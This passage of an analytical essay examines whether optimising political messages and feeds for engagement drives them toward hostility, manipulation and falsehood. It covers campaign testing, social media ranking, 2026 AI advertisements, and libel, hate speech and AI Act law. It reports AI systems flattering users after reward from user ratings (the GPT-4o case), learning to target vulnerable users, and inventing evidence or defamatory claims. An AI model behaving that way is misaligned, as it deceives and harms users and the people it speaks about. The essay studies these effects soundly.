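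Most of these advertisements attacked or promoted a candidate, so they also provide little evidence about messages that blame a group. Voters might respond differently to an attack on newcomers than to an attack on a senator's record. The archive contains only Democratic advertisements, although Lau and colleagues found no sign that the attacker's party affected whether an attack succeeded.

Changes in votes are also much harder to measure than clicks. In an appendix, Hewitt and colleagues estimate that advertisements have about a hundredth of the effect in a real campaign that they have in a survey. A campaign could not easily detect so small an effect from one advertisement. It can instead run a survey experiment for about $2.50 per participant, but platforms report clicks at almost no extra cost. A sender who cares about votes may therefore optimise for attention because it is easier to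 measure, and hostile messages will then have an advantage that they would not have if the sender optimised for votes.

Negative campaigning can do harm that none of these measures includes. Lau and colleagues found that it reduced people's trust in government and their sense that they could influence politics. The effects were small but fairly consistent. A campaign has little reason to count this harm, because it affects the campaign's opponents too.

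### Donations

The findings on hostility and donations conflict. Jacob and colleagues found that members of Congress who used more insults did not raise more money. In the Niskanen Center's *If we don't like polarizing politicians, why do we get them?*, a researcher who studies congressional newsletters and tweets says that partisan attacks are associated with more fundraising but do not win votes. The disagreement may come from what each study counted, since a partisan attack need not contain a personal insult.

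Motte roughly estimates that the extra likes on a toxic tweet are worth about $0.57 in small contributions, based on another study's figures on how likes relate to donations. A thousand such tweets would bring in $570, which is a weak incentive on its own. The estimate also assumes that people who like an insult are as willing to donate as people who like other tweets.

Apart from the Obama campaign's tests, none of these findings comes from an experiment that sent donors different appeals. Well-known politicians may raise more money and feel freer to insult people, so a correlation could appear even if donors disliked the insults. Members in safe seats have less need to raise money, which could hide a correlation even if insults did bring in donations. The Obama tests were randomised, but the success of "I will be outspent" can't show that alarming appeals usually raise the most money.

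Donations may reward hostility more than votes do. Most people on a campaign's mailing list already support it, so an appeal that would offend opponents or independents does little harm if they never see it. The campaign may still lose supporters who dislike the tone, but it will see this loss only if it tracks later donations and unsubscribe requests.

### Persuading opponents and rallying supporters

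Negative content measurably attracts attention, and hostile content probably does too, so a system rewarded for attention has an incentive to produce them. A system rewarded for changing opponents' minds may not have this incentive, because attacks do not reliably win votes and can damage the attacker.

Attacks may be meant mainly to rally supporters, a benefit that tests of persuasion miss. An advertisement that changes no one's mind can still help win an election if it brings more of the candidate's supporters to the polls. *Emotional Campaigning in Politics* (2022) found that anger at a political advertisement could motivate people to support a candidate, but the effect depended on whether the advertisement came from the viewer's own party. Being moved by an advertisement could have a similar effect, so a campaign may be able to rally supporters without hostility.

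Motte supports the objection more directly. He compared voters who answered a large survey just before and just after their representative posted an unusually toxic burst of tweets. Intentions to vote for the representative rose by 2.4 percentage points on average in the following week. The increase was mostly among voters who shared the representative's politics, while strong opponents became less likely to support the representative. Voting intentions returned to their earlier level within a week, so the effect would matter most just before an election. People who intend to vote for someone also may not turn out.

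Evidence on actual turnout supports the objection less. Lau and colleagues combined 57 findings and estimated that negative campaigning has an average effect on turnout of about zero. They found some sign that attacks encourage committed partisans to vote and discourage independents, but only nine studies addressed the question, and the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Jacob and colleagues found no link between insults and larger election victories.

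Such averages can still hide opposite effects on different groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) criticises research on digital campaigning for often neglecting these differences. It studies a third way to gain from a message, keeping the other side's supporters at home. Hewitt and colleagues did examine partisan groups separately and still found that advertisement traits predicted success inconsistently. However, they measured support for candidates and excluded advertisements designed purely to raise turnout, so their results can't establish whether hostility mobilises people.

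The result of a test can therefore depend as much on whose responses the sender measures as on which responses. Suppose a message attacking the rival's supporters brings out 200 more of the sender's supporters to vote, but also angers 100 more of the rival's supporters into voting and leads 60 independents to switch from the sender to the rival. Each switch reduces the sender's margin by two votes, so the margin changes by 200 − 100 − 120, a fall of 20 votes. A test on a mailing list of the sender's supporters would record only the gain of 200.

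If only 40 independents switched, the same message would gain the sender 20 votes, so a campaign that measured everyone's response could still have an incentive to send it.

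## Has drift been observed on platforms and in campaigns?

Something close to drift has happened on social media and in at least one widely used chatbot. Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people more hostile posts than a chronological feed did, and people who get likes for expressing outrage later post slightly more of it. The evidence from election campaigns is weaker. Campaigns test their messages, and many of those messages are manipulative, but nobody outside the campaigns has shown that testing made them manipulative.

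Real cases are harder to interpret than experiments because people can respond to feedback on purpose. A party that notices that its angry posts spread further may decide to write more of them. The feedback gives the party an incentive, but it might have written angrier posts anyway.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would rank posts by how much "meaningful social interaction" they were likely to produce. Its stated aim was to strengthen ties between friends and family. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal later obtained internal documents about the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), their article on the documents, reports that staff had also worried that users were commenting and posting less.

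Facebook measured success with a points system. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a substantial comment 30. Leaving aside adjustments for how well the people knew each other, a holiday photo with 100 likes would score 100, while a post with 20 likes and ten long comments from people arguing about it would score 320.

Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that under its new ranking, a list of things white people are guilty of saying had spread widely, largely because people were arguing about it, while BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care struggled. Political parties in Europe told Facebook's researchers something similar. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and explicitly attributed the shift to the new ranking.

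This is unusually direct testimony about cause, since the people who changed the messages said why. But the figure is the team's own estimate, and blaming Facebook is convenient for a party that has become more negative. Facebook told the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. A comparison with similar parties that barely used Facebook would help settle whether it caused the change, but the documents the Journal described do not seem to include one.

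Better evidence comes from Facebook's later changes to the points. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post, in *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (2021), report that the company's data scientists found in 2019 that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. In September 2020, Facebook cut the value of an angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not fall. A general souring of politics can't easily explain why the content changed when the reward did. However, this evidence covers only what the ranking showed people, so it leaves open whether the parties went back to writing milder posts.

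The Journal's documents also show that in 2020 Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares, because tests had found that removing the boost reduced false content. When staff proposed extending the change to other subjects, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, did not want to if it would reduce engagement. Facebook had not intended its ranking system to spread falsehoods in 2018, but by 2020 it knew about this side effect and was weighing it against engagement.

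### Pages run for money

The Polish case is harder to interpret because a party may want to attack its opponents out of political conviction, even if the ranking didn't reward it. Some of Facebook's most successful political publishers had no political convictions.

During the 2016 US election, people in the Macedonian town of Veles ran at least 140 websites about American politics. Craig Silverman and Lawrence Alexander of BuzzFeed News interviewed several of the owners for *How Teens in the Balkans Are Duping Trump Supporters With Fake News* (2016). The owners wanted advertising income and did not care who won. Some had tried left-wing or pro-Bernie Sanders stories, but stories for supporters of Donald Trump did best on Facebook, so they concentrated on those. The sites' most successful stories were nearly all false or misleading.

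The owners of these sites had no political preference, so feedback plainly determined which side the sites took. Feedback probably also pushed the sites toward falsehood, but the owners were willing to publish false stories, and a publisher with scruples might have responded differently to the same traffic figures. The owners also chose the audience that earned them the most at one moment in one election, so their experience is weak evidence that falsehood always suits one side of politics.

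The business had grown by 2019. In MIT Technology Review, Karen Hao described an internal Facebook report from October of that year on troll farms, which are organised groups that coordinate to post provocative material (*Troll farms reached 140 million Americans a month on Facebook before 2020 election*, 2021). Groups in Kosovo and Macedonia ran about 15,000 pages with mostly American audiences. They ran 19 of the 20 largest pages aimed at American Christians and many of the largest aimed at Black Americans.

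About three quarters of the Americans who saw this material had never followed any of the pages. Facebook's system had put the posts in their feeds because other people had engaged with them. The farms hardly needed to test anything themselves, since they could copy posts that were already popular and rely on Facebook's ranking to spread them. This amounts to best-of-n selection, with posts from across Facebook as the drafts. However, a popular post copied to a Christian page could as easily be a prayer as an attack on another religion, and the report's figures measure only reach, not how much of the material was divisive or deceptive.

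### What Twitter's ranking selected

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected two sets of tweets for each of about 800 Twitter users in February 2023. One set was the first tweets in the feed that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had produced. The other was the tweets the user would have seen if Twitter had instead shown the latest posts from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about both sets.

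The chronological feed provides the baseline that most other cases lack. Among political tweets, the comparison came out as follows.

| Political tweets that | Chronological feed | Engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed hostility to the other political side | 38% | 46% |

The ranking therefore raised the share of hostile political tweets by about a fifth. This could happen without anyone at Twitter intending it. The comparison holds the user and the time constant, so an unusually hostile week in politics can't explain the increase. But the ranked feed could include tweets from accounts the user didn't follow, and some of the increase may come from those tweets rather than from ranking itself.

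Users also said whether they wanted to see each tweet. They slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but not the ranked political tweets, which left them feeling worse about the other side. The usual defence of the ranking, that it gives people what they want, therefore fails for political tweets. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, although the new order may have favoured tweets that users already agreed with. Stated preferences are also imperfect evidence of what people want, because people may be reluctant to admit that they enjoy conflict.

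A large experiment on Facebook had more mixed results. For three months around the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). Those users saw less uncivil content, which agrees with the Twitter audit, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected that Facebook had emergency measures in place during part of the study, which probably made the ranked feed less misleading than usual. Even allowing for this, ranking can increase uncivil content without increasing content from untrustworthy sources.

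### People who learn from likes

A ranking system can only choose among posts that people have written, so the posts themselves become more hostile only if people change what they write. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tests whether they do.

Researchers used a trained classifier to identify which of 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people expressed moral outrage. Half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court and half about an airline that had a passenger dragged off a plane. People who received more likes and shares than usual for an outraged tweet expressed more outrage afterwards. The effect was small, with a doubling of feedback raising outrage the next day by about 2% to 3%.

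Observational data can't fully rule out that likes and outrage rise together only because a scandal is growing. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, with 240 people in total, in an imitation of Twitter where the researchers controlled the likes. Participants chose which of two tweets to post, one outraged and one neutral, and learned to choose outrage when it brought more likes. This supports a causal effect, though choosing between ready-made tweets for points is very different from deciding what to say under one's own name.

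The observational data also suggest that this kind of learning levels off. People in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage but reacted less to feedback, perhaps because outrage was already normal among their friends and they had less left to learn. Motte's finding that the most toxic members of Congress gained nothing from further toxicity fits the same pattern.

Politicians seem to learn the same way. Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2023), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, scored all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009 and found that incivility rose by 23% over a decade. Uncivil tweets tended to get more likes and retweets, and the more approval they got, the more uncivil the politicians' later tweets were.

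Frimer and colleagues conclude that feedback explains part of the rise in incivility, but it is uncertain how much. The decade included Trump's first campaign and most of his first term, which gave both parties other reasons to be uncivil. A member who becomes angrier may also attract angrier followers, who then reward the anger. The study also measured incivility, which is not the same as hostility between groups.

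### Testing and manipulation in political emails

Email has no ranking system of this kind, so any optimisation is done by the sender. Mathur, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and political organisations in the 2020 US election cycle. Their main conclusion is the paper's title, *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*.

They looked for six tactics that get people to open an email. Three use the way the inbox displays a message to deceive the reader, for example by making a mass mailing look like part of an existing conversation. The median active sender used at least one of these in 5% of emails. The other three are forms of clickbait and pressure, such as sensational subject lines, and the median sender used them in 37%. Some emails were also deceptive in the body, such as by misleadingly promising that another donor would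 match the reader's gift.

The gap between 5% and 37% matters for the argument about drift because a campaign that cared only about opens might be expected to use fake replies more often than these senders did, unless the replies worked badly or damaged its reputation too much. Most senders mainly used tactics that annoy people without plainly lying to them.

Mathur and colleagues also showed that senders were testing these tactics. They had signed up with email addresses in different parts of the country and saw the same sender try different versions on different recipients. This establishes that testing and manipulation occurred in the same campaigns, which we can't conclude from the Obama campaign's stories.

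The evidence does not establish that testing came before the manipulative tactics. A consultant who knows that "Re:" gets emails opened can put it in every subject line without running a test, and other campaigns can copy the idea. The researchers could see the versions of the emails but not the test results, and they had no emails from comparable campaigns that did not test. If testing causes the manipulation, the tactics should become more common within a campaign as it runs more tests, and winning versions should contain them more often than losing ones. The campaigns have the data needed to check both predictions.

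### A chatbot that learned to flatter

In one case, the company that ran the optimisation published its own account. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025).

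OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

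This closely resembles what Williams and colleagues had produced in the laboratory with simulated ratings, and it meets several of the conditions for drift. OpenAI had a baseline because it could compare the update with the version it replaced. Nobody had asked for flattery, and the company had no obvious interest in the result, which embarrassed it.

But OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data. It thought that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they may have made the model more flattering. It did not publish a test in which only the ratings differed, or measure publicly how much more the model flattered. A company explaining a public failure also has some reason to prefer an honest technical mistake to other explanations. OpenAI's account makes user ratings a probable cause but does not show how much they contributed.

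OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release and relied on the favourable results. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because the model had been trained to be liked.

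The case shows drift toward telling individuals what they want to hear. Whether the model also became more hostile to other groups is unknown.

### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns used many AI-made advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project found them by searching for advertisements with an AI disclaimer, following news reports and looking for AI visuals while coding television and online advertisements (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The totals rose quickly from those in the project's first count, published in May in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*.

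| Count | AI advertisements | Spending | Republican or conservative sponsors | Democratic or liberal sponsors | Carried an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 70% of ads | 18% of ads | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% of ads, 83% of spending | 11% of ads, 14% of spending | 31% |
| To 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% of ads, 88% of spending | 12% of ads | 27% |
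| Last count | nearly 300 | over $187 million | over 90% of spending | not given | fewer than half |

The October figures come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). The last row comes from UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*, which relays a CNBC report on the project's data. The project found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 cycle.

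All these totals are too low, because an advertisement can use AI without showing it. The disclosure rates are probably too high, because searching for disclaimers easily finds labelled advertisements, while an unlabelled one is counted only if somebody notices the AI. The fall from 48% to 27% could therefore mean that sponsors disclosed less or that the researchers became better at spotting unlabelled advertisements.

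Many of the advertisements invented scenes. Front Line Action, a political committee aligned with the Republican senator Ted Cruz, paid for one in which Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughs at cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". IBTimes UK reports that the advertisement also included a fabricated family photo of women in full-length veils and claimed that his "family values" were wrong for the state. In Texas, the group Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made advertisements within days, all mocking James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate. In one, according to PolitiFact, a lifelike Talarico appears to say that Jesus "helped me reckon with my whiteness".

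The El-Sayed advertisement is divisive in the strict sense because it invites viewers to distrust a candidate over his religion. It carried an AI disclaimer, which shows that a campaign can comply with a disclosure rule and still set one group against another.

None of this is evidence of drift. Somebody at Front Line Action decided what the cards would show, and an AI system drew it. The committee defended the result as "grounded" in El-Sayed's public statements. The Wesleyan figures cover finished advertisements, not earlier versions or test results. The growth in spending shows that AI became cheap and popular. One campaign ad maker said a scene that once cost $2 million to film could be generated for $200,000, according to IBTimes UK.

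It is also unclear how many viewers the invented scenes deceived. Jones Walker's *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It* (2026) reports that some researchers thought most of the material was closer to caricature than to convincing forgery. But even caricature can mislead, as it did in North Carolina, where a Republican state senator's advertisement showed an AI version of his opponent, who owns a yoga studio, in physically impossible poses. Although the advertisement labelled this version as AI, supporters still asked her why she had agreed to be filmed.

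### Whether the advertisements worked

NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) gathered the views of strategists and voters after the election. Many of the candidates whom the AI-generated advertisements supported lost. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought the advertisements were often too absurd to persuade anyone, and Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, could not recall a memorable one.

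These opinions do not fully support the headline. Candidates lose for many reasons, and the president's party, the Republicans in 2026, usually does badly in midterms. Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas shows how little can be learned from election results about whether deepfakes work. In the Republican primary, an AI-generated advertisement supporting Paxton showed his rival, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat, and Paxton won. His campaign and supporters then made several deepfakes of Talarico in the general election, which Paxton lost.

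The scale of other spending makes such inferences even weaker. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), advertisers in Senate races alone spent $463 million in the two weeks to 11 October. That is about two and a half times the spending the project found on AI advertisements in the whole cycle. If the average advertisement has as small an effect in a real campaign as Hewitt and colleagues estimate, no one could tell from election results whether the AI advertisements did better or worse than others.

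New York University's Center for Technology Policy suggested before the election that AI advertisements would probably be better at mobilising supporters or raising money than at changing votes, according to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026). If so, the choice of measure would matter here too. Operatives warned in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) that deepfakes could backfire by making voters think their makers are dishonest. Talarico began ending his own advertisements with the line "Made by humans, not A.I.", evidently seeing an advantage in this.

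### Whether campaigns let AI choose their messages

The reporting on the midterms describes most of the parts of an automated testing loop, but not the whole of it in use.

In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, which Greenwood reports, 83% of political professionals used AI for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. Their uses included drafting and refining scripts, writing fundraising emails and analysing data. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns also experimented with AI that exchanges text messages with voters and sometimes tries to persuade them. Such a system receives a response to everything it sends, which is the feedback an optimiser needs, but it can hold conversations without learning which ones succeed.

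Testing messages on simulated audiences comes closer to selection. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, describes the promise of focus groups made up of hundreds or thousands of AI characters with different ages, religions and regional identities. A campaign that used whichever speech these characters preferred would be deliberately doing what El and Zou did in their election experiment, and could expect similar side effects. There are doubts within the industry, where Greenwood (2026), in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, accepts that such characters may make some useful predictions but argues that they are fundamentally different from people.

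The advertisements that Wesleyan counted don't appear to come from mass testing. They cost more than $600,000 each on average, which suggests a fairly small number of finished spots with a lot of airtime. An automated system would more likely produce thousands of cheap variations. It would probably be used for emails, texts and small online advertisements, and the project's search for AI visuals would miss nearly all of its output. Campaigns also have good reason to keep their test results from rivals.

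Steinhauser expects campaigns to use the data collected in 2026 for AI advertisements aimed at specific people based on their online behaviour. Such targeting would recreate the conditions in which Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to single out vulnerable users.

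## What would a ban on libel, hate speech or manipulation have to say?

A campaign could try to prevent drift by instructing its message system never to libel anyone, spread hatred or manipulate people. This instruction is less clear than it sounds, because each of these is a legal category with several elements, and only some of those elements are visible in the words of a message. The others depend on the facts, on what the sender knew or on how the message affected its audience. The law also differs between countries.

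### The elements of libel

Libel is publishing a damaging false statement about someone, in writing or another lasting form. The table lists the usual elements and how far a reader could judge each one from the message alone.

| Element | Visible in the message? | Other evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of fact, not opinion | Often | How the audience would have understood it |
| An identifiable person | Usually | Local knowledge, if the message describes someone without a name |
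| Falsity | No | Records or witnesses |
| Publication to a third person | No | Who received it |
| Fault | No | What the sender knew and checked |
| Harm to reputation | Partly | Who read it and whether they believed it |

American and English libel law differ most over the elements that can't be judged from the words alone. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials in the United States have had to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the chance that it was, whether or not the publisher felt any spite. The Supreme Court later extended the rule to other public figures. The evidence must be "clear and convincing", a demanding standard that Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025) describes. Such claims can still survive a motion to dismiss, as the governor of California's suit did in Delaware Superior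 Court's *Gavin C. Newsom v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2026).

English law has no special rule for public figures. Under the Defamation Act 2013, the claimant must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. The publisher then has to prove that the statement was substantially true. An honest mistake is generally no defence, but a publisher has one if they reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest.

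Suppose a language model invents a claim about a candidate, a reward model picks that draft, and the campaign sends it without anyone reading it. The candidate could probably sue successfully in England if the harm was serious, but in the United States would struggle to show that anybody knew the claim was false. A rule based on the author's knowledge is least effective against the falsehoods that drift produces, because nobody knowingly wrote them.

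### One candidate, four sentences

The candidate in the earlier example voted for a budget that closed one hospital and opened a larger one. Suppose her name is Ann Marsh, she took no bribes, and a month after the vote she sold her house and bought another.

| Message | Type | United States | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marsh took a bribe to close the hospital." | False fact | Libel if the sender knew it was false or recklessly ignored the risk | Libel if it does serious harm and no defence applies |
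| "Marsh's vote to close the hospital was heartless." | Opinion | Lawful | Lawful if an honest person could hold the opinion |
| "Marsh voted to close the hospital. A month later, she bought a house. Draw your own conclusions." | Insinuation | Possibly libel, with the same proof of knowledge or recklessness | Libel if readers would take it as an accusation of bribery and it does serious harm |
| "Marsh voted to close a hospital." | True but misleading | Lawful | Almost certainly lawful |

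The message about the house contains no false sentence, so a fact-checker who scored each claim separately would pass it. It can still be libellous because courts also consider what a statement implies. English judges decide what the words would mean to an ordinary reasonable reader, and the sender would have to prove that meaning true. California's courts protect pure opinion but not opinion that implies false facts, according to a summary of the authorities in the Newsom case. Images can imply things too. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's overview *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) describes a class action against xAI over sexualised pictures made by its Grok chatbot. The plaintiff argues that the pictures gave the false impression that she had posed for them.

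An argument like that would not help Marsh against the last message. She did vote to close a hospital, and supporting an unpopular policy is not misconduct. The message misleads voters more about hospital care than about her character. A system could therefore send it to every voter in the county without libelling anyone.

A narrower rule in British election law, section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, prohibits false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, unless the person who made them had reasonable grounds to believe them. The Act has no equivalent rule for statements about a candidate's policies. In 2010 an election court removed a Labour MP, Phil Woolas, over leaflets that falsely accused his opponent of courting Muslim extremists. His campaign had also tried to stir up racial resentment, but that was not the ground for his removal.

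### False statements by AI systems

Courts have begun to apply these elements to text that no person wrote. The first major American ruling came from Georgia in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and it replied with an invented allegation that Mark Walters, a radio host, was involved in embezzlement. Walters then sued OpenAI, as Tedone (2026) recounts in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. The company argued that its outputs were too "probabilistic" to count as statements of fact. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, it also denied publishing anything, pointing to terms of use that make users responsible for what they generate.

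Walters lost on almost every element he had to prove. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the court's reasons. Riehl knew that ChatGPT invents things and had seen its warnings, so a reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and the court held that knowing a system can make mistakes is not negligence in itself. Because he was a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, but an expert testified that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce such errors, and Walters did not rebut this. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

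Goldman thinks little can be learned from such a weak case. But he points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, future suits of this kind will fail. He adds that a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that courts use to judge it.

Later claimants have had stronger facts. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a lawsuit against Google, whose Bard chatbot had allegedly spread false accusations of sexual assault against him and linked him to a white supremacist (Claims Journal, 2026). Google had argued that the chatbot did not legally publish the statements and that no identifiable audience had relied on them, according to Digital Watch's *Defamation risks emerge in Google AI chatbot lawsuit*. The ruling does not show that Starbuck will win, and Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026),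 a discussion featuring the law professor Eugene Volokh, describes Delaware's rules for starting a case as unusually permissive. It also explains why Section 230, which protects websites from liability for their users' posts, does not cover text generated by a company's own AI.

Starbuck's hardest task is to prove actual malice. Judge Adams describes the case as one in which AI tools allegedly served "the defamatory ends of their makers". Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls Starbuck's theory of proof "sensational", since it relies on a chatbot's output that allegedly implicated its own maker. That output would be poor evidence by itself, because a chatbot that produces false accusations of crimes can just as easily produce a false account of its developer's motive.

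Telling the company about the error is a more ordinary way to establish knowledge. James Keene says he warned Google several times that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, wrongly described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He had served 17 months for a marijuana offence. The Chinese-language World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗* states that the false summary stayed online for at least two months. In September 2026, a federal court in Illinois accepted two of Google's grounds for dismissal, rejected two others and allowed Keene to amend his complaint.

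Wolf River Electric, a solar company with 200 employees, claims the kind of harm that Walters lacked. It alleges that customers left after an AI system generated a false statement that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. Quinn Emanuel reports that a federal court returned the case to the state courts in January 2026.

German courts have moved faster. In May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that linked two publishers to fraud, using claims that appeared in none of the cited sources. In September, a court in Aachen acted against an AI answer that attributed real criminal proceedings to the wrong doctor. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* reports both rulings and a June decision in Berlin that treated AI Overviews as search results, not as Google's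 own speech. The Berlin case concerned trademarks, and the AI summary had repeated its sources accurately. No higher court has resolved the disagreement, since Google reportedly settled the Munich case after announcing an appeal.

The contrast with Walters arises partly because Walters wanted money, while the German claimants asked for orders to stop the statements. German law does not require fault for such orders. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* explains that the Munich court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the answer themselves.

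All of these cases concern companies whose systems answered questions. A campaign that sends an AI-written email has a weaker defence, because it chose the recipients, plainly published the message and probably did not warn readers that it might be false. In the United States, however, it could still argue that nobody on its staff knew the claim was false.

### The same message in two countries

American law does not recognise hate speech as a category that the government may ban. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the state can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The First Amendment does not protect true threats either. Neither exception depends on whether the speaker expresses hatred of a group.

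Section 130 of Germany's Criminal Code makes it a crime to incite hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, to call for violent or arbitrary measures against it, or to attack its human dignity through insults or malicious defamation. In each case, the speech must be capable of disturbing the public peace. The maximum sentence is five years.

At a minimum, a 2008 EU Framework Decision requires member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. States may limit the offence to conduct that is likely to disturb public order or is threatening, abusive or insulting, so what counts as an offence varies even within the EU.

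Suppose a campaign emails 50,000 people about immigrants from an invented country: "Ruritanians are vermin. Drive them out of our towns." The email would be lawful in the United States because it does not call for immediate illegal action. Someone who sent it in Germany would risk prison. The first sentence attacks people's dignity by comparing them to vermin, the second may count as a call for arbitrary measures, and the size of the mailing makes a disturbance of the peace easier to show. Shouting the same words to an angry crowd outside a Ruritanian family's house could be criminal incitement in the United States too.

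Now suppose the email reads, "Ruritanian newcomers are the reason you can't see a doctor." This is divisive in the strict sense but probably lawful in both countries. German courts must consider innocent readings before they convict. In 2010, the Federal Constitutional Court overturned convictions over a poster campaign that called for sending foreigners home, because the lower courts had not adequately shown that it attacked foreigners' human dignity.

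A reader can usually tell which group a message is about, unless it uses coded terms. Careful readers often disagree about whether the words incite hatred. Imminence and the risk to public peace depend on the place, the time and the audience. Telling a model to avoid "illegal hate speech" is therefore not enough for an AI developer with users in both Germany and the United States. The developer has to either apply different rules to different recipients or apply the German rule everywhere and block speech that Americans have a constitutional right to publish.

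### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025, and it comes closer than libel or hate speech law to covering drift itself. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not legally binding, break the prohibition into four conditions that must all hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
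2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

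The ban can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns deceptive techniques "simply because this increases their performance", for instance through reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues' prosecutor learned to invent evidence in almost exactly this way. Occasional false statements by a generative model may fall outside the ban, but the Commission is stricter about systems that operate in sensitive areas such as elections. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

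The condition about changed decisions is unusually easy for an optimiser to meet. When a campaign tests a message against a control group, the difference in donations is direct evidence that the message changed some people's decisions. An honest appeal can also change decisions, so the legal test depends heavily on whether the message impaired people's ability to make an informed one.

In its guidelines, the European Commission describes lawful persuasion as transparent, based on relevant and accurate information, and able to appeal to emotion as well as reason. An angry speech can meet that description, but a misleading selection of facts might not. The Commission also cites an EU consumer law ruling that accurate information can mislead through its presentation. A regulator would need to know what the audience understood as well as what the sender wrote.

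The ban is hard to apply to campaigns mainly because it requires significant harm. The guidelines concentrate on physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, which broader harm to society may aggravate. A supporter who gives $25 because of a false alarm has hardly suffered significant financial harm. A voter may regret backing the wrong candidate because of one, but a misinformed vote does not fit easily into any of the four types. A system that incites violence against a minority fits much better. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly because the penalties are high.

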